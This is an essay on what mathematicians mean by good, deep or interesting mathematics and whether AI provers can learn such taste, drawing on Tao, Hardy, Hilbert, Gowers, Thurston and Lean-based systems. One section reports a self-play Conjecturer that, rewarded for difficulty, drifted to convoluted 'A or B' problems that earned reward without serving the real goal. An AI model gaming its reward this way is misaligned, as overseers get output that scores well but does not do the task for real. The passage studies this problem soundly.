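# What mathematicians mean by good mathematics, and whether AI systems can learn it

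## Why a correct proof is not yet good mathematics

There are infinitely many prime numbers, the whole numbers above 1 that have no divisors except 1 and themselves. The 100th prime is 541. School arithmetic is enough to prove both statements. To prove the first, take any whole number n, multiply together all the numbers from 1 to n, and add 1. Dividing the result by any number from 2 to n leaves a remainder of 1, so its smallest prime factor must be larger than n. For example, n = 5 gives 121, which is 11 times 11. Since this works for every n, there is always a larger prime. To prove the second, write out the numbers from 2 to 541, cross out every multiple of the nine primes up to 23 except those primes themselves, and count the 100 numbers that remain.

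Euclid proved that there are infinitely many primes, and students still learn his proof. The theorem also leads to a harder question, how the primes thin out as numbers grow, which number theorists have studied for centuries. The fact that 541 is the 100th prime leads to the fact that 547 is the 101st, and to infinitely many others like it. Both theorems have correct proofs, so correctness cannot explain why only Euclid's is a landmark. Mathematicians explain it with words such as depth, fruitfulness, beauty and insight. Researchers who build mathematical software tend to speak of interestingness, meaning how much a statement, problem or definition deserves attention in the judgment of some person, community or program. Taste is the ability to choose, before anyone knows the outcome, problems, conjectures and definitions that turn out to be worth the effort.

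A proof is a series of steps that follow fixed rules of logic from axioms, the agreed starting points, to a conclusion. A theorem is a statement that has a proof, and a lemma is a theorem used mainly as a step towards another. A conjecture is a precise statement that someone puts forward as probably true but nobody has proved. A definition fixes the meaning of a term, such as "prime", and is neither true nor false, so a proof cannot justify it.

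### More theorems than anyone could want

A machine could list theorems for ever by starting from some axioms and applying every rule in every possible way. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, show how fast the list grows with what they call their "silliest example", which produces only theorems that nobody would want to read. Joining every pair of k proved statements with the word "and" gives roughly k² theorems, and the next round joins those in pairs. After j rounds there are about k to the power 2^j theorems, so ten statements yield about 10^32 after five rounds.

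*Compression is all you need* (Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues, 2026) describes the mathematics that people discover and value as "a vanishingly small subset" of all valid deductions. But a statement can also hold people's attention without a proof. Goldbach's conjecture has done so since 1742. The conjecture is that we can get any even number from 4 upwards by adding two primes. Aksenov and colleagues grant that the conjecture interests people, but it might be true and have no proof. Their account of mathematics would then leave it out, because the account rests on proof.

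### What a proof check establishes

A proof assistant is software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Most of the recent AI work uses Lean, a programming language and proof checker that the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura released in 2013. Two years later, Lean had only a small community of users, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), but by 2021 the mathematician Peter Scholze was asking that community to check a complicated new proof.

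A Lean user states a theorem and then builds the proof with tactics, small programs that each advance the argument by one step. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tactic that picks out the smallest factor of n! + 1, where n! is the product of the numbers from 1 to n. This is the central step in the proof about primes above. Lean uses the tactics to assemble a complete proof object, which a core program called the kernel accepts or rejects. Mathlib, Lean's main shared library of mathematics, holds hundreds of thousands of definitions, lemmas and theorems.

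In November 2026 this machinery met a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of the primes, in 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on four grounds:

- The formal statement is correct. It was already part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted it.
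- The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and obtained the same exported proof.
- The code proves that statement and no other. Two independent tools compared the theorem at the end of the code with Mathlib's version.
- The proof is valid. Several checkers accepted it, two of which come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one.

The first criterion requires human judgment, since somebody has to confirm that the formal sentence means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. But that judgment is only about meaning, so a Lean proof that the 100th prime is 541 could satisfy all four criteria just as well.

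Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that all 175,187 modules compiled without error and that one independent kernel checked the full proof in under 28 minutes. No human has read the whole proof. Levent Alpöge, who produced it with Anthropic's model Claude, estimates that a readable version would run past 250,000 pages (Pagel, 2026, *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*). No one has yet found and explained the ideas in it. Terence Tao (2026) says in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that a proof no human can properly explain is incomplete even after formal verification. Whether or not one agrees, the kernel's check does not explain the proof.

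Every theorem in Mathlib has passed the same kind of correctness check, but the contributors who write its files name only some of them as main results in the documentation. In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Gangloff (2026) counted 3,205 such results. Since all the theorems passed the check, the contributors must have chosen these for some reason other than correctness.

### What a prover learns from its reward

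An automated theorem prover is a program that searches for proofs by itself. Finding a proof is much harder than checking one, because a search may run for ever if the statement has no proof, while a check always finishes. The main achievement of one early prover, which Martin Davis programmed in 1954, was to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. Many current provers build on a language model, a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict what comes next and can therefore write text, including Lean code.

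Such provers improve through reinforcement learning. The program makes an attempt and receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Lean suits this method because it can check millions of attempts without a human referee. AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind system that Hubert and colleagues describe, trained this way on around 80 million formal statements, which a language model had produced by translating about a million problems from ordinary language. Even an inaccurate translation could be used for training, because the prover could still try to prove or disprove it. Each tactic lowered the score by one point, so shorter proofs scored higher.

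That is a sensible way to train a prover, but the score does not depend on how important the theorem is. An unbranched proof of ten tactics scores −10 whether it settles a famous question or a mistranslated exercise. Preferring short proofs does not help, because it only compares proofs of a statement that someone else has supplied. A system free to pick its own statements would score best by choosing ones that a single tactic can prove.

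Rewarding difficulty as well as correctness does not necessarily produce good mathematics. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a Solver to prove statements and a Conjecturer to invent practice problems for it. The Solver received a reward of 1 for a proof that Lean accepted and 0 otherwise. The Conjecturer received nothing for problems that the Solver never solved or solved most easily, and otherwise received more for harder problems. Over a long run with no further control, the Conjecturer's statements became convoluted. More than 80 per cent eventually had conclusions of the form "A or B", and the conclusions grew longer. These problems were hard enough to be rewarded but did little to help the Solver with the problems that mattered.

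The drift stopped when Bailey and colleagues added a Guide, another copy of the same language model, which scored each invented problem for its relevance to an unsolved target and for clean formulation. People read generated problems, noted what was wrong with them, and wrote instructions telling the Guide to mark down problems with those flaws. Even then, "good" meant only useful for solving a fixed set of 3,323 problems, mostly of school and undergraduate level.

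The same problem arises in theory. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, prove that if theorems are linked closely enough, a prover and a conjecturer can together make the number of provable theorems grow exponentially over successive rounds. But they say that increasing this number is not a sufficient goal, because the added theorems could just be increasingly complicated arithmetic. Tao describes the general problem as Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Solving a hard problem used to produce new techniques, trained students and better theory as well, so mathematicians could use solved problems as a measure of all of these. A machine built only to solve problems can do so without producing the other benefits.

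### Four decisions

By December 2026, AI systems had proved famous open conjectures, including the Riemann hypothesis. People posed most of the questions, and Gangloff notes that in the year's results the systems worked towards a fixed objective within existing concepts.

In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) argue that mathematicians will still have to formulate and prioritise questions even if they are no longer very important for proving theorems. Etingof and Gerovitch allow that AI may eventually become better at formulating and prioritising too. These are different tasks, and taste governs at least four decisions: which open problem to attack, which statement to conjecture, which definition to adopt, and which finished result to keep and publish.

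Someone choosing an open problem knows its statement but must guess how hard it is and what a solution would bring. Cheap proofs change that judgment. Tao cites a controlled test, the second batch of the First Proof project, in which seven of ten unpublished research problems each received an acceptable solution from at least one of four AI systems, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. At such prices mathematicians can attempt a great many problems, and the limit becomes the time of people able to digest the answers.

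To conjecture is to propose a statement that nobody has posed before. Its value can be clear long before anyone proves it. Pagel recalls that mathematicians spent a century proving results that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and by the time the proof came almost nobody doubted the hypothesis. A fruitful conjecture can even be false. Algebraists had worked on the Jacobian conjecture since 1939 when an AI-assisted counterexample refuted it in July 2026.

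A proof checker is least useful for definitions, because it can confirm only that they are well formed. Yet the choice of concept can matter more than the theorem. In 1824 Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula built from arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. A few years later Évariste Galois attached to each equation a group, roughly the ways of permuting its solutions that preserve the algebraic relations among them, and showed that the structure of the group determines whether such a formula exists. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) points out that mathematicians have essentially forgotten Abel's original proof, while Galois's concepts transformed algebra. Gangloff discusses another example, Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation, in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of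 mathematical creativity* (2026). Before there was anything to prove, Turing had to notice that a clerk mechanically following a rulebook could be treated as a mathematical object.

Tao starts with the goal of solving as many unsolved problems as possible, then repeatedly amends it. He adds verification because solutions can be wrong, and clear exposition because a proof can be verified without anyone understanding it. Even a readable proof achieves little until other mathematicians take it up. The last stage is what he calls canonicalization, in which mathematicians restate the result in its natural generality, replace its first proof with the right one, and work it into the textbooks. This stage is the slowest, and he considers it the most valuable. However, his account starts from a problem that someone has already stated, and he leaves theory building for a separate analysis.

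Barkeshli and colleagues' criteria for an autonomous discovery agent separate several of these abilities: proposing theorems, proposing definitions, and selecting a few proposals as discoveries. Some evidence supports this separation. Gangloff fitted a formula that weighs measurable features of a theorem, such as the length of its proof relative to its statement, to predict which theorems Mathlib's contributors name as main results. Within a subfield, it ranked a named theorem above an unnamed one in 78 per cent of pairs (an AUROC of 0.78, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). When Gangloff applied the weights learned on theorems to Mathlib's definitions, the AUROC fell to 0.522. The features may simply suit theorems better, since weights fitted to the definitions reached only 0.609. Even so, the theorem weights achieved only about a fifth of that improvement over chance.

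A good record of choosing which results to keep may also be weak evidence of skill at choosing what to conjecture, because a finished result comes with its proof. Gangloff tried to pick out the results that authors state in their introductions, using 20,144 research papers. Features of the proof gave an AUROC of 0.626, while features of the statement, which are all anyone has when making a conjecture, gave 0.529.

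## What mathematicians say makes mathematics good

Tao's *What is good mathematics?* (2007) lists 21 things that mathematicians might mean by "good mathematics" and ends the list with "etc., etc." Eight are things a researcher can do well: solve problems, develop techniques, build theories, find insights, make discoveries, apply mathematics elsewhere, set out a vision and show taste. Another four are exposition, teaching, publicity, and work on the foundations, history and philosophy of mathematics. The other nine are qualities of the work itself: it can be rigorous, beautiful, elegant, creative, useful, strong, deep, intuitive or definitive. Of these, a proof assistant checks only rigour, and Tao notes that most of the others are somewhat subjective.

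His example of good taste is a research goal that is "inherently interesting" and affects important topics, themes or questions. A mathematician can show taste in this sense by choosing such a goal, even if they never reach it.

Tao does not turn the list into a definition. The qualities have no natural ranking, and mathematicians weigh them differently, partly because fields need different things at different times. A young field may need conjectures and experiments, while an older one may need a theory to organise its results. A fixed definition could also lead people to overlook unfamiliar kinds of progress. But Tao also rejects the view that all contributions matter equally, because money, attention and journal pages are scarce and somebody has to allocate them. He thinks each field should hold a partial consensus and keep revising it. Pursuing one quality at the expense of the rest does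 harm. He imagines one field that refines and generalises its results for their own sake until it becomes ornate and aimless, and another full of astounding conjectures that nobody can hope to prove. The Conjecturer that Bailey and colleagues rewarded for difficulty drifted in much the same way.

Still, Tao thinks work that is good in one of these 21 senses tends to lead to work that is good in others. He therefore offers the "tentative conjecture" that a universal notion of quality may lie behind them all, and he supports it with one long example.

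### Szemerédi's theorem

An arithmetic progression is a run of equally spaced numbers, such as 5, 11, 17, 23, 29. By Szemerédi's theorem, every set of whole numbers with positive density contains arithmetic progressions of every finite length. A set has positive density if, roughly, it includes at least some fixed share, say one per cent, of the numbers from 1 to N for arbitrarily large N. The set can otherwise be as irregular as one likes.

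Before Szemerédi's theorem, Bartel van der Waerden had proved that if someone gives every whole number one of finitely many colours, the numbers of some colour contain arithmetic progressions of every finite length. His proof gave only an enormous bound on how far one must count before a single-colour progression of a given length appears. Tao credits Paul Erdős and Pál Turán with good taste for pursuing better bounds, partly to learn whether the primes contain arbitrarily long progressions. One of the conjectures they made in this work became Szemerédi's theorem.

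Counterexamples came first, when Felix Behrend built sets that are only moderately sparse but contain no three-term progression. They refuted the most ambitious of the conjectures and showed that many elementary methods could not prove the others. Any proof of those would have to be non-trivial, and so presumably interesting.

Klaus Roth then proved the three-term case with Fourier analysis, which breaks a function into regular waves. Timothy Gowers summarizes the argument in a few lines in his 2000 essay *The Two Cultures of Mathematics*. If no wave stands out, the set is essentially random and contains plenty of three-term progressions. If one does, the set is denser along some shorter progression, and the argument can be repeated there. Density cannot exceed 1, so the process must eventually stop.

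Roth and many others failed to extend the method to longer progressions. By 2007 mathematicians had four proofs of the full theorem:

- Endre Szemerédi found a purely combinatorial proof. For it he developed his regularity lemma, by which the points of any large network fall into a bounded number of groups, with the links between almost any two groups looking random.
- Hillel Furstenberg used ergodic theory, which studies the long-run behaviour of systems that change over time. He showed that the theorem is equivalent to a statement about such systems: for any sizeable set of states, some states return to the set at several equally spaced times.
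- Imre Ruzsa and Szemerédi had used the regularity lemma to derive Roth's theorem from a fact about triangles in networks. Several groups extended this idea to hypergraphs, whose links can join more than two points, and so reached progressions of every length.
- Gowers returned to Fourier analysis. He showed that the usual Fourier test of randomness fails for progressions of four or more terms, and replaced it with a stronger one.

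Furstenberg's proof established only what Szemerédi had already proved, but Tao says Furstenberg too showed taste in seeking it. His method later yielded many new theorems, including versions of Szemerédi's theorem in higher dimensions. Gowers's example of the Fourier test failing was closely related to examples that Furstenberg and Benjamin Weiss had found in ergodic theory. Gowers's proof also gave much better bounds for van der Waerden's theorem, which Erdős and Turán had wanted from the start. Szemerédi's proof could not give such bounds because it used van der Waerden's theorem at two key points.

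None of the four proofs was strong enough for the primes, which thin out so much that their density is zero. Ben Green and Tao proved that a dense part of a sparse set behaves as if it were dense among all the whole numbers, provided the sparse set looks random enough. Their proof combined Gowers's methods with ideas from hypergraphs and ergodic theory. They also needed a random-looking set in which the primes are dense, and found almost exactly that in a paper on gaps between primes by Daniel Goldston and Cem Yıldırım. This let them prove that the primes contain arbitrarily long arithmetic progressions. Goldston and Yıldırım had retracted their paper because of an unrelated error, which they later repaired. Tao concludes that a piece of mathematics need not be correct in every detail to be valuable to later, rigorous work.

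Tao concludes that good mathematics depends both on "local" qualities, such as elegance or strength, and on the "global" quality of building on earlier achievements and encouraging later ones. On this view, local qualities matter partly as signs that a piece of work belongs to this larger development. Since nobody knows in advance what later work will follow, mathematicians rely on what he calls an undefinable sense that a piece of work is "on to something".

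One success story, told by someone who took part in it, is weak evidence for a general claim. A footnote also describes an exception. Saharon Shelah's "brilliantly creative" proof of van der Waerden's theorem gave the best known bounds until Gowers's work, but by 2007 nobody had successfully integrated its ideas into the rest of the subject. Tao expected that this would happen eventually, but one can say the same of any admired work that has not yet influenced other work.

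### Fermat's equation and the number 8712

In *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940), the number theorist G. H. Hardy judges mathematics by its beauty and its seriousness. A serious theorem connects significant ideas, and an idea is significant if it has natural and illuminating links with many other mathematical ideas. Such a theorem will probably lead to important advances, but these are only evidence of its quality and do not make it serious. Hardy compares this to poetry, where Shakespeare influenced the English language far more than the playwright Thomas Otway did, but was the better poet because he wrote better poetry.

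Hardy considers a chess problem genuine mathematics, and thinks it can be beautiful, but he does not call it serious, because people would think in the same way if nobody had invented chess. Another of his examples of mathematics that is not serious is that, apart from trivial cases such as 2112, the only four-digit numbers that are multiples of their reversals are 8712 = 4 × 2178 and 9801 = 9 × 1089. This suits a puzzle column, but the statement and its proof are too special to generalise in any significant way. By contrast, the proof that no fraction has a square equal to 2 works with little change for 3, 5 and many other numbers. The result also forced Greek mathematicians to give up the assumption that any two lengths are whole multiples of some common unit, and to build a new theory of proportion. Hardy does not want unlimited generality, however, because he finds a property dull if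 too many objects share it. He also asks for depth, which he pictures as layers of ideas and finds even harder to define than generality.

Hardy admires unexpectedness, inevitability and economy in a proof. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes has all three. Its argument takes a surprising form, its conclusion is inescapable, and its tools are childishly simple for such a far-reaching result. Hardy considers working through a list of cases one of the duller forms of argument. The proof that 541 is the 100th prime, for example, consists almost entirely of checking cases.

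Hardy's examples are theorems whose proofs he already knows, whereas David Hilbert (1902) judged unsolved problems in *Mathematical Problems*, the translation of a lecture he gave in Paris in 1900. He wanted a problem to be clear and easy to grasp, difficult enough to entice people without being completely inaccessible, and a guidepost towards hidden truths. But he warned that it is often impossible to judge a problem's value correctly in advance, because the value depends on what science gains from the problem.

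Hilbert's example was Fermat's Last Theorem, then unproved, which says that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. He called it a "very special and apparently unimportant problem". But work on it led Ernst Kummer to ideal numbers, which restore unique factorisation in some extensions of the whole numbers where a number can break into primes in more than one way. By 1900 the generalised form of this idea was central to number theory.

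On its face, Fermat's statement is about as special as the one about 8712, since both are claims that some condition on whole numbers has few solutions or none. Fermat's differs because of what people had to invent while trying to prove it. This fits Gangloff's finding that the proof of a result gave better clues than its statement about whether authors highlight it.

Fermat's theorem came up again in July 2026, when three mathematicians at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia discussed what they value in mathematics. In Quanta Magazine's transcript, *Live from ICM 2026* (2026), Ravi Vakil calls Goldbach's conjecture far less interesting than Fermat's theorem, because Fermat's is part of a long and rich story. Alex Kontorovich adds that nobody would care about the equation for its own sake, but that attempts to prove the theorem led to one breakthrough after another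 until it was proved in the 1990s. Their argument compares what the two problems have led to so far. By that measure, Fermat's problem would have looked much worse before the nineteenth century, so the comparison does not show that Goldbach's is a poor problem to work on now.

### Problem solvers and theory builders

Hilbert believed that anyone who looks for methods "without having a definite problem in mind" mostly looks in vain. But the geometer Michael Atiyah said in a 1984 interview, which Gowers quotes, that he had never started with a particular goal, "except the goal of understanding mathematics". He moved around, talked to people, and followed up whatever questions emerged.

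Gowers treats this as a difference between two cultures. Problem solvers think the point of understanding mathematics is to get better at solving problems, while theory builders think the point of solving problems is to understand mathematics better. Most mathematicians see some truth in both views but agree more strongly with one. In *The Two Cultures of Mathematics*, a blog post named after Gowers's essay, the philosopher David Corfield (2007) used the distinction to explain why Tao's aesthetic differs from the one category theorists admire.

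In 2000 theory building had the higher standing, which Gowers explains with an argument from Atiyah, who acknowledged a debt to Henri Poincaré and Hermann Weyl. Mathematicians produce far more than anyone can remember, and the results that last are those that later generations can organise coherently and explain concisely. This is why abstraction and generalisation matter so much. By this standard combinatorics, Gowers's own subject, looks like a collection of isolated problems. Gowers responds that general principles do organise it, but they are too vague to state as theorems.

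His main example is a proof by Erdős about acquaintances. Among any six people, there are at least three who all know each other or three who are all strangers. R(k) is the smallest number of people that guarantees k mutual acquaintances or k mutual strangers, and R(3) = 6. To show that R(k) is large, one needs a large group in which neither occurs. Erdős decided by coin toss whether each pair knew each other, rather than constructing such a group explicitly. Any k people form k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so the chance that all their coins agree is 2 × 2^(−k(k−1)/2). With 32 people and k = 10, there are about 64.5 million possible sets of ten, and the coins in each set have a 1 in 2^44 chance of all agreeing. The expected number of sets whose coins all agree is therefore about 0.000004. Because this average is below 1, some arrangement must have no such set, so R(10) is greater than 32. In general,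 the same calculation gives R(k) ≥ 2^(k/2).

According to Gowers, this result is famous because people learned from it to try a random choice whenever the best arrangement seems likely to be evenly spread out. Problems that used to look impossible become almost trivial to someone who has absorbed the idea. The result is not famous for its applications or its difficulty, and it did not settle a long-standing problem. Anyone judging it by how often later papers cite it as a step, or by how hard it was to prove, would have missed its importance.

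Gowers picks problems on similar grounds. In 2000 the best upper bound for R(k) was roughly 4^k, and nobody knew whether a smaller number could replace the 4. He spent many months on this because the known argument uses only small neighbourhoods of a few points, and a better bound seemed to need an argument about the whole network, which would almost certainly be a major new technique. He was nearly embarrassed to admit how highly he rated the problem, because he knew many mathematicians would regard it as a puzzle, perhaps like Hardy's reversed digits.

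Both cultures can lose touch with the rest of science. Hilbert thought that the oldest problems in every branch of mathematics came from experience, and that later ones arose from pure thought, until the outside world forced new questions on mathematicians again. John von Neumann, who also worked in physics and computing, thought this return to experience was necessary. In *The Mathematician* (1947), he argues that mathematical ideas begin in experience, but that once they exist, mathematicians develop them for almost entirely aesthetic reasons. He warns that a subject is in danger of degenerating when it is far from its empirical source or after much abstract "inbreeding". The warning sign is a "baroque" style, and the only remedy he sees is to bring in more or less directly empirical ideas.

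Hardy would have resisted this, because he was interested in mathematics only as a creative art and found the practically useful parts comparatively dull. But von Neumann's worry applies whether or not mathematics should be useful. If the members of a field set their standards by each other's work, those standards can drift along with the work, and nobody inside will notice. Tao's imaginary ornate field has the same fault, though he thinks connections with either the sciences or other branches of mathematics can correct it.

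### Understanding as the product

In his 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics*, William Thurston says that mathematicians produce human understanding of mathematics, and that theorems are only part of how they do so. He compares them to people new to computers, who may print out the first 10,000 primes and then find that they really wanted understanding rather than a list.

Thurston's evidence comes from his own career. As a young man he proved a series of dramatic theorems about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers. Within a couple of years other mathematicians were leaving the subject and advising students to stay out of it. Thurston thinks they left because his papers relied on background that few readers shared and because he had left little for anyone else to get credit for, not because he had exhausted the subject. When he later turned to three-dimensional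 spaces, he sent notes explaining his ways of thinking to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people, and he was slow to publish everything he could prove. That field flourished, and he concludes that people had wanted his ways of thinking more than his proofs.

The two episodes from Thurston's career were in different subjects, so we can't separate the effect of his explanations from everything else that differed. *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* (Jaffe and Quinn, 1994) also points out that Thurston was an extraordinarily powerful mathematician. It argues that he might gain enough understanding through informal channels, but should be careful about assuming that others can. Thurston also had a stake in the argument. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) notes that he was answering an earlier paper by Jaffe and Quinn that criticised speculative mathematics and used his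 own work as an example, calling it "a grand insight delivered with beautiful but insufficient hints". People who quote Thurston's essay often leave this out. He was not asking for looser standards of proof, and he says so in the essay.

Thurston's view conflicts most directly with Hardy's. Hardy opens the *Apology* by calling exposition "work for second-rate minds", while Thurston thinks a theorem is wasted if nobody else learns it. The speakers in Philadelphia sided with Thurston. Akshay Venkatesh questioned whether proof is the central activity of mathematics and compared his own work to storytelling: he explores a landscape and looks for a way to make it engaging for his colleagues. Vakil said that mathematicians had always valued this kind of understanding and had used various proxies for it, and that AI now forces them to examine those proxies. Hardy's dismissal of exposition is hard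 to reconcile with "always". Steven Strogatz, one of the hosts, said that Hardy's essay "did a lot to damage our values", and Vakil agreed.

The proxies are a current concern because they used to work. In a September 2026 guest post on Tao's blog, cited in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), Bryna Kra says that deep theorems became a way to identify deep thought because they were scarce and difficult, and that AI then broke this system. In 2007, Tao thought the tendency of good work to lead to other good work hinted at a universal notion of quality. In his 2026 lecture at the congress, he treats it as a link between goals that Goodhart's law can break. His list of goals now also includes building a community of mathematicians and letting the next generation guide the subject.

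An audience member asked whether anyone was trying to measure beauty, depth and interest, so that people would know which of hundreds of AI proofs to read. The panel was unenthusiastic. Vakil does not think aesthetic judgment can be mechanised, and is pleased about that. In his experience, mathematicians from different countries and school systems can hear a new theorem and agree that it is amazing. Kontorovich mentioned Fields Medallists with an h-index of four, meaning they have four papers with at least four citations each, but not five with at least five. But he also said that different people value the same result differently, and that he had dismissed results he later saw as breakthroughs. If experts change their minds as they learn more, their first impressions are weak evidence of quality, whether or not anyone quantifies them.

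### What the accounts offer someone making a choice

All these writers value connections, but they look for different kinds. Hardy looks for connections between ideas, which exist whether or not anyone follows them up. Tao looks for connections to earlier and later mathematics, Gowers to principles that people can reuse, and Thurston to what other people come to understand. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis meets some of these writers' standards but not others. It meets Hilbert's demand that a finite number of logical steps establish the solution, but it has not yet led to the new methods he expected from a great problem. Thurston would say that most of the work remains. The theorem is still serious by Hardy's standard, though it is hard to imagine him finding a proof of 17 million lines economical.

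Gowers gives the most usable advice for choosing an open problem, which is to find out why the known methods fail and prefer a problem whose solution would have to overcome that failure in a general way. Hilbert's criteria of clarity and moderate difficulty are easier to check, but a good puzzle also meets them, so they don't distinguish good research problems from puzzles.

There is less evidence about what makes a conjecture good. Erdős and Turán's conjectures were fruitful even though Behrend refuted the boldest of them, so mathematicians can make good conjectures without being right every time. A good conjecture may also take time to be recognized. Thurston conjectured that every three-dimensional space breaks into pieces with a certain kind of geometry, which went against thirty years of trends in the field. He recalls that topologists needed a while to understand what the conjecture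 meant and what it was good for.

Hardy's and Atiyah's criteria are most useful for judging finished results. Hardy's tests apply to a theorem together with its proof, while Atiyah asks whether later mathematicians will be able to fit the result into an organised body of knowledge. Thurston would add that someone has to explain the result to those mathematicians.

Definitions get the least attention. Tao includes well-chosen notation under good theory, and Hilbert admires ideal numbers, but mainly for what they made possible. Thurston comes closest to discussing the effect of a new term. The word "group" replaced "a system of substitutions satisfying" a list of conditions, and "manifold" replaced a long passage about coordinates and determinants. He is not sure that either term advanced experts' insight at the time, but both made existing insights much easier to pass on.

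## What depth and fruitfulness mean

Mathematicians often call a theorem deep without saying what they mean. In *On the Depth of Szemerédi's Theorem*, Arana (2014) reports that more than a hundred articles in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, have used the word since the 1920s, but that there is no widely shared account of depth. Arana quotes the number theorist Daniel Shanks, who admitted that he had never seen an exact definition.

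Arana wrote for a 2014 conference on mathematical depth, whose papers appeared in a 2015 special issue of *Philosophia Mathematica*. *On the Depth of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem* (Cheng, 2020) lists the five criteria for depth that had the most support at the conference. A deep result connects fields that seemed unrelated, involves concepts foreign to its own statement, finds order in chaos, organises or explains other facts, or transforms a field. The list does not include difficulty, though that may be the first thing the word "deep" suggests.

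Arana takes it for granted that Szemerédi's theorem is deep, because so many mathematicians say it is, and asks what makes it deep. He considers whether it is the talent of the people who worked on the theorem, including four Fields medalists. But outstanding mathematicians also prove minor results, so their involvement is at most a sign of depth.

### Long and difficult proofs

Shanks suggested that a theorem is deep if its proof takes a great deal of work. Szemerédi's original proof of his theorem took so much that his paper includes a flow chart to guide the reader through it. But a proof can be long without being deep. For example, finding the millionth prime by crossing out multiples takes far more steps than finding the 100th, but it requires no more ideas.

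Gowers gives a better version in *What counts as a trivial piece of mathematics?*, where a deep theorem depends on a long chain of ideas, each involving a significant insight. Cheng describes the proof of Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem in the same terms. The theorem is, roughly, that any consistent system of axioms for arithmetic that a machine could list leaves some arithmetical statement neither provable nor refutable. Gödel coded formulas and proofs as numbers, showed that arithmetic can express the relation between a proof and what it proves, and then built a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability. By this standard, we can't judge how deep the Riemann hypothesis is from 17 million lines of Lean, because nobody yet knows how many ideas they contain.

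A theorem's difficulty also fades over time. Gödel's proof is now standard material for first-year graduate students in logic, and the theorem that no fraction has a square equal to 2 may now seem too simple to be deep. Arana worried that somebody could find an easy proof of Szemerédi's theorem tomorrow, which would make the theorem shallow if depth meant difficulty. Renling Jin has since published a 27-page proof, *A Simple Combinatorial Proof of Szemerédi's Theorem via Three Levels of Infinities* (2023). In their introduction to it, the journal's editors still call the theorem a cornerstone of its subject, and they attribute its status partly to its many proofs and the further mathematics that came from them.

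Defining a theorem's depth by its proof is hard when the theorem has many proofs, because somebody has to decide which one counts. Choosing the shortest or simplest does not help much, since we would still need to know what makes that proof deep.

### Links between distant subjects

Philosophers call a proof impure if it uses concepts foreign to the statement it proves. Furstenberg's proof of Szemerédi's theorem is impure because it uses systems that change over time, which do not appear in the theorem's statement. Cheng says that every theorem he knows of with a reputation for depth has an impure proof. Ryan argues in *Szemerédi's Theorem* (2021) that impurity and explanatory power go together in contemporary mathematics.

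But Furstenberg, while still an undergraduate, also proved that there are infinitely many primes by using topology, the general study of continuity. His proof is impure, yet short and easy enough for other undergraduates to follow. Szemerédi's own proof of his combinatorial theorem is purely combinatorial, and the committee that gave him the Abel Prize in 2012 praised its "exceptional depth". Anyone can also make a proof impure by inserting an irrelevant calculation with complex numbers.

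A useful link between two subjects should let people apply knowledge of one to the other. Tao compared the proofs of Szemerédi's theorem to a Rosetta Stone, and Arana develops the comparison by saying that a mathematician who knows one proof can translate part of what they learned from it into another field. This requirement excludes an irrelevant calculation, from which people learn nothing about either subject. The requirement would be harder to apply to a theorem with only one known proof.

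### Explaining why a theorem holds

*Depth and Explanation in Mathematics* (Lange, 2015) argues that, at least sometimes, one proof is deeper than another because it gives a deeper account of why the theorem holds. *Proving Quadratic Reciprocity* (D'Alessandro) illustrates a similar idea with Pythagoras's theorem. The most popular proof, which rearranges triangles and squares, is convincing but works only for squares.

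An older proof starts with a line from the right angle that meets the longest side at a right angle. This line cuts the triangle into two smaller triangles with the same angles as the original. If their areas are a and b and the original's area is c, then a + b = c. We then attach a figure of the same shape, such as a square or a semicircle, to the longest side of each of the three triangles. Each figure's area is the same multiple k of its triangle's area, so ka + kb = kc. The longest sides of the small triangles are the two shorter sides of the original, so choosing squares gives Pythagoras's theorem. The proof shows that the theorem is about similar figures in general, and that squares are one case.

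But an explanation need not be deep. Suppose we want to count the ways to choose k sets, in order, from n objects so that no object belongs to all k sets. Each object can belong to any combination of the sets except all k, which leaves 2^k − 1 options per object and (2^k − 1)^n ways in total. This argument explains the answer completely, but nothing in it is hidden. D'Alessandro calls such proofs transparent, and reserves "deep" for proofs that derive a result from a remote and more fundamental source.

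As D'Alessandro describes it, Lange considers one explanation deeper than another if it answers all the same "why" questions and some more. D'Alessandro objects that it is often unclear which questions a proof answers, and that their number is a poor measure of how hidden the reasons were. Mathematicians also call theorems deep before agreeing on an explanation. Quadratic reciprocity, a law about remainders that Carl Friedrich Gauss first proved in 1796, had 246 known proofs by 2019. Some mathematicians think a simple counting proof explains it best, while others prefer a proof from advanced algebra.

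### The theory around a theorem

Hardy's image of layers suggests measuring a theorem's depth by how much theory lies beneath it. His example was the prime number theorem, according to which the number of primes up to N is close to N divided by its natural logarithm. He thought it deep because the proof needed the most powerful methods of the theory of functions. But Martin Davis, who programmed the 1954 prover, points out in *Current issue of Philosophia Mathematica devoted to mathematical depth* (2015) that Erdős and Atle Selberg later proved it without those methods. Davis adds that, by some accounts, the older proof is nonetheless more interesting in many ways.

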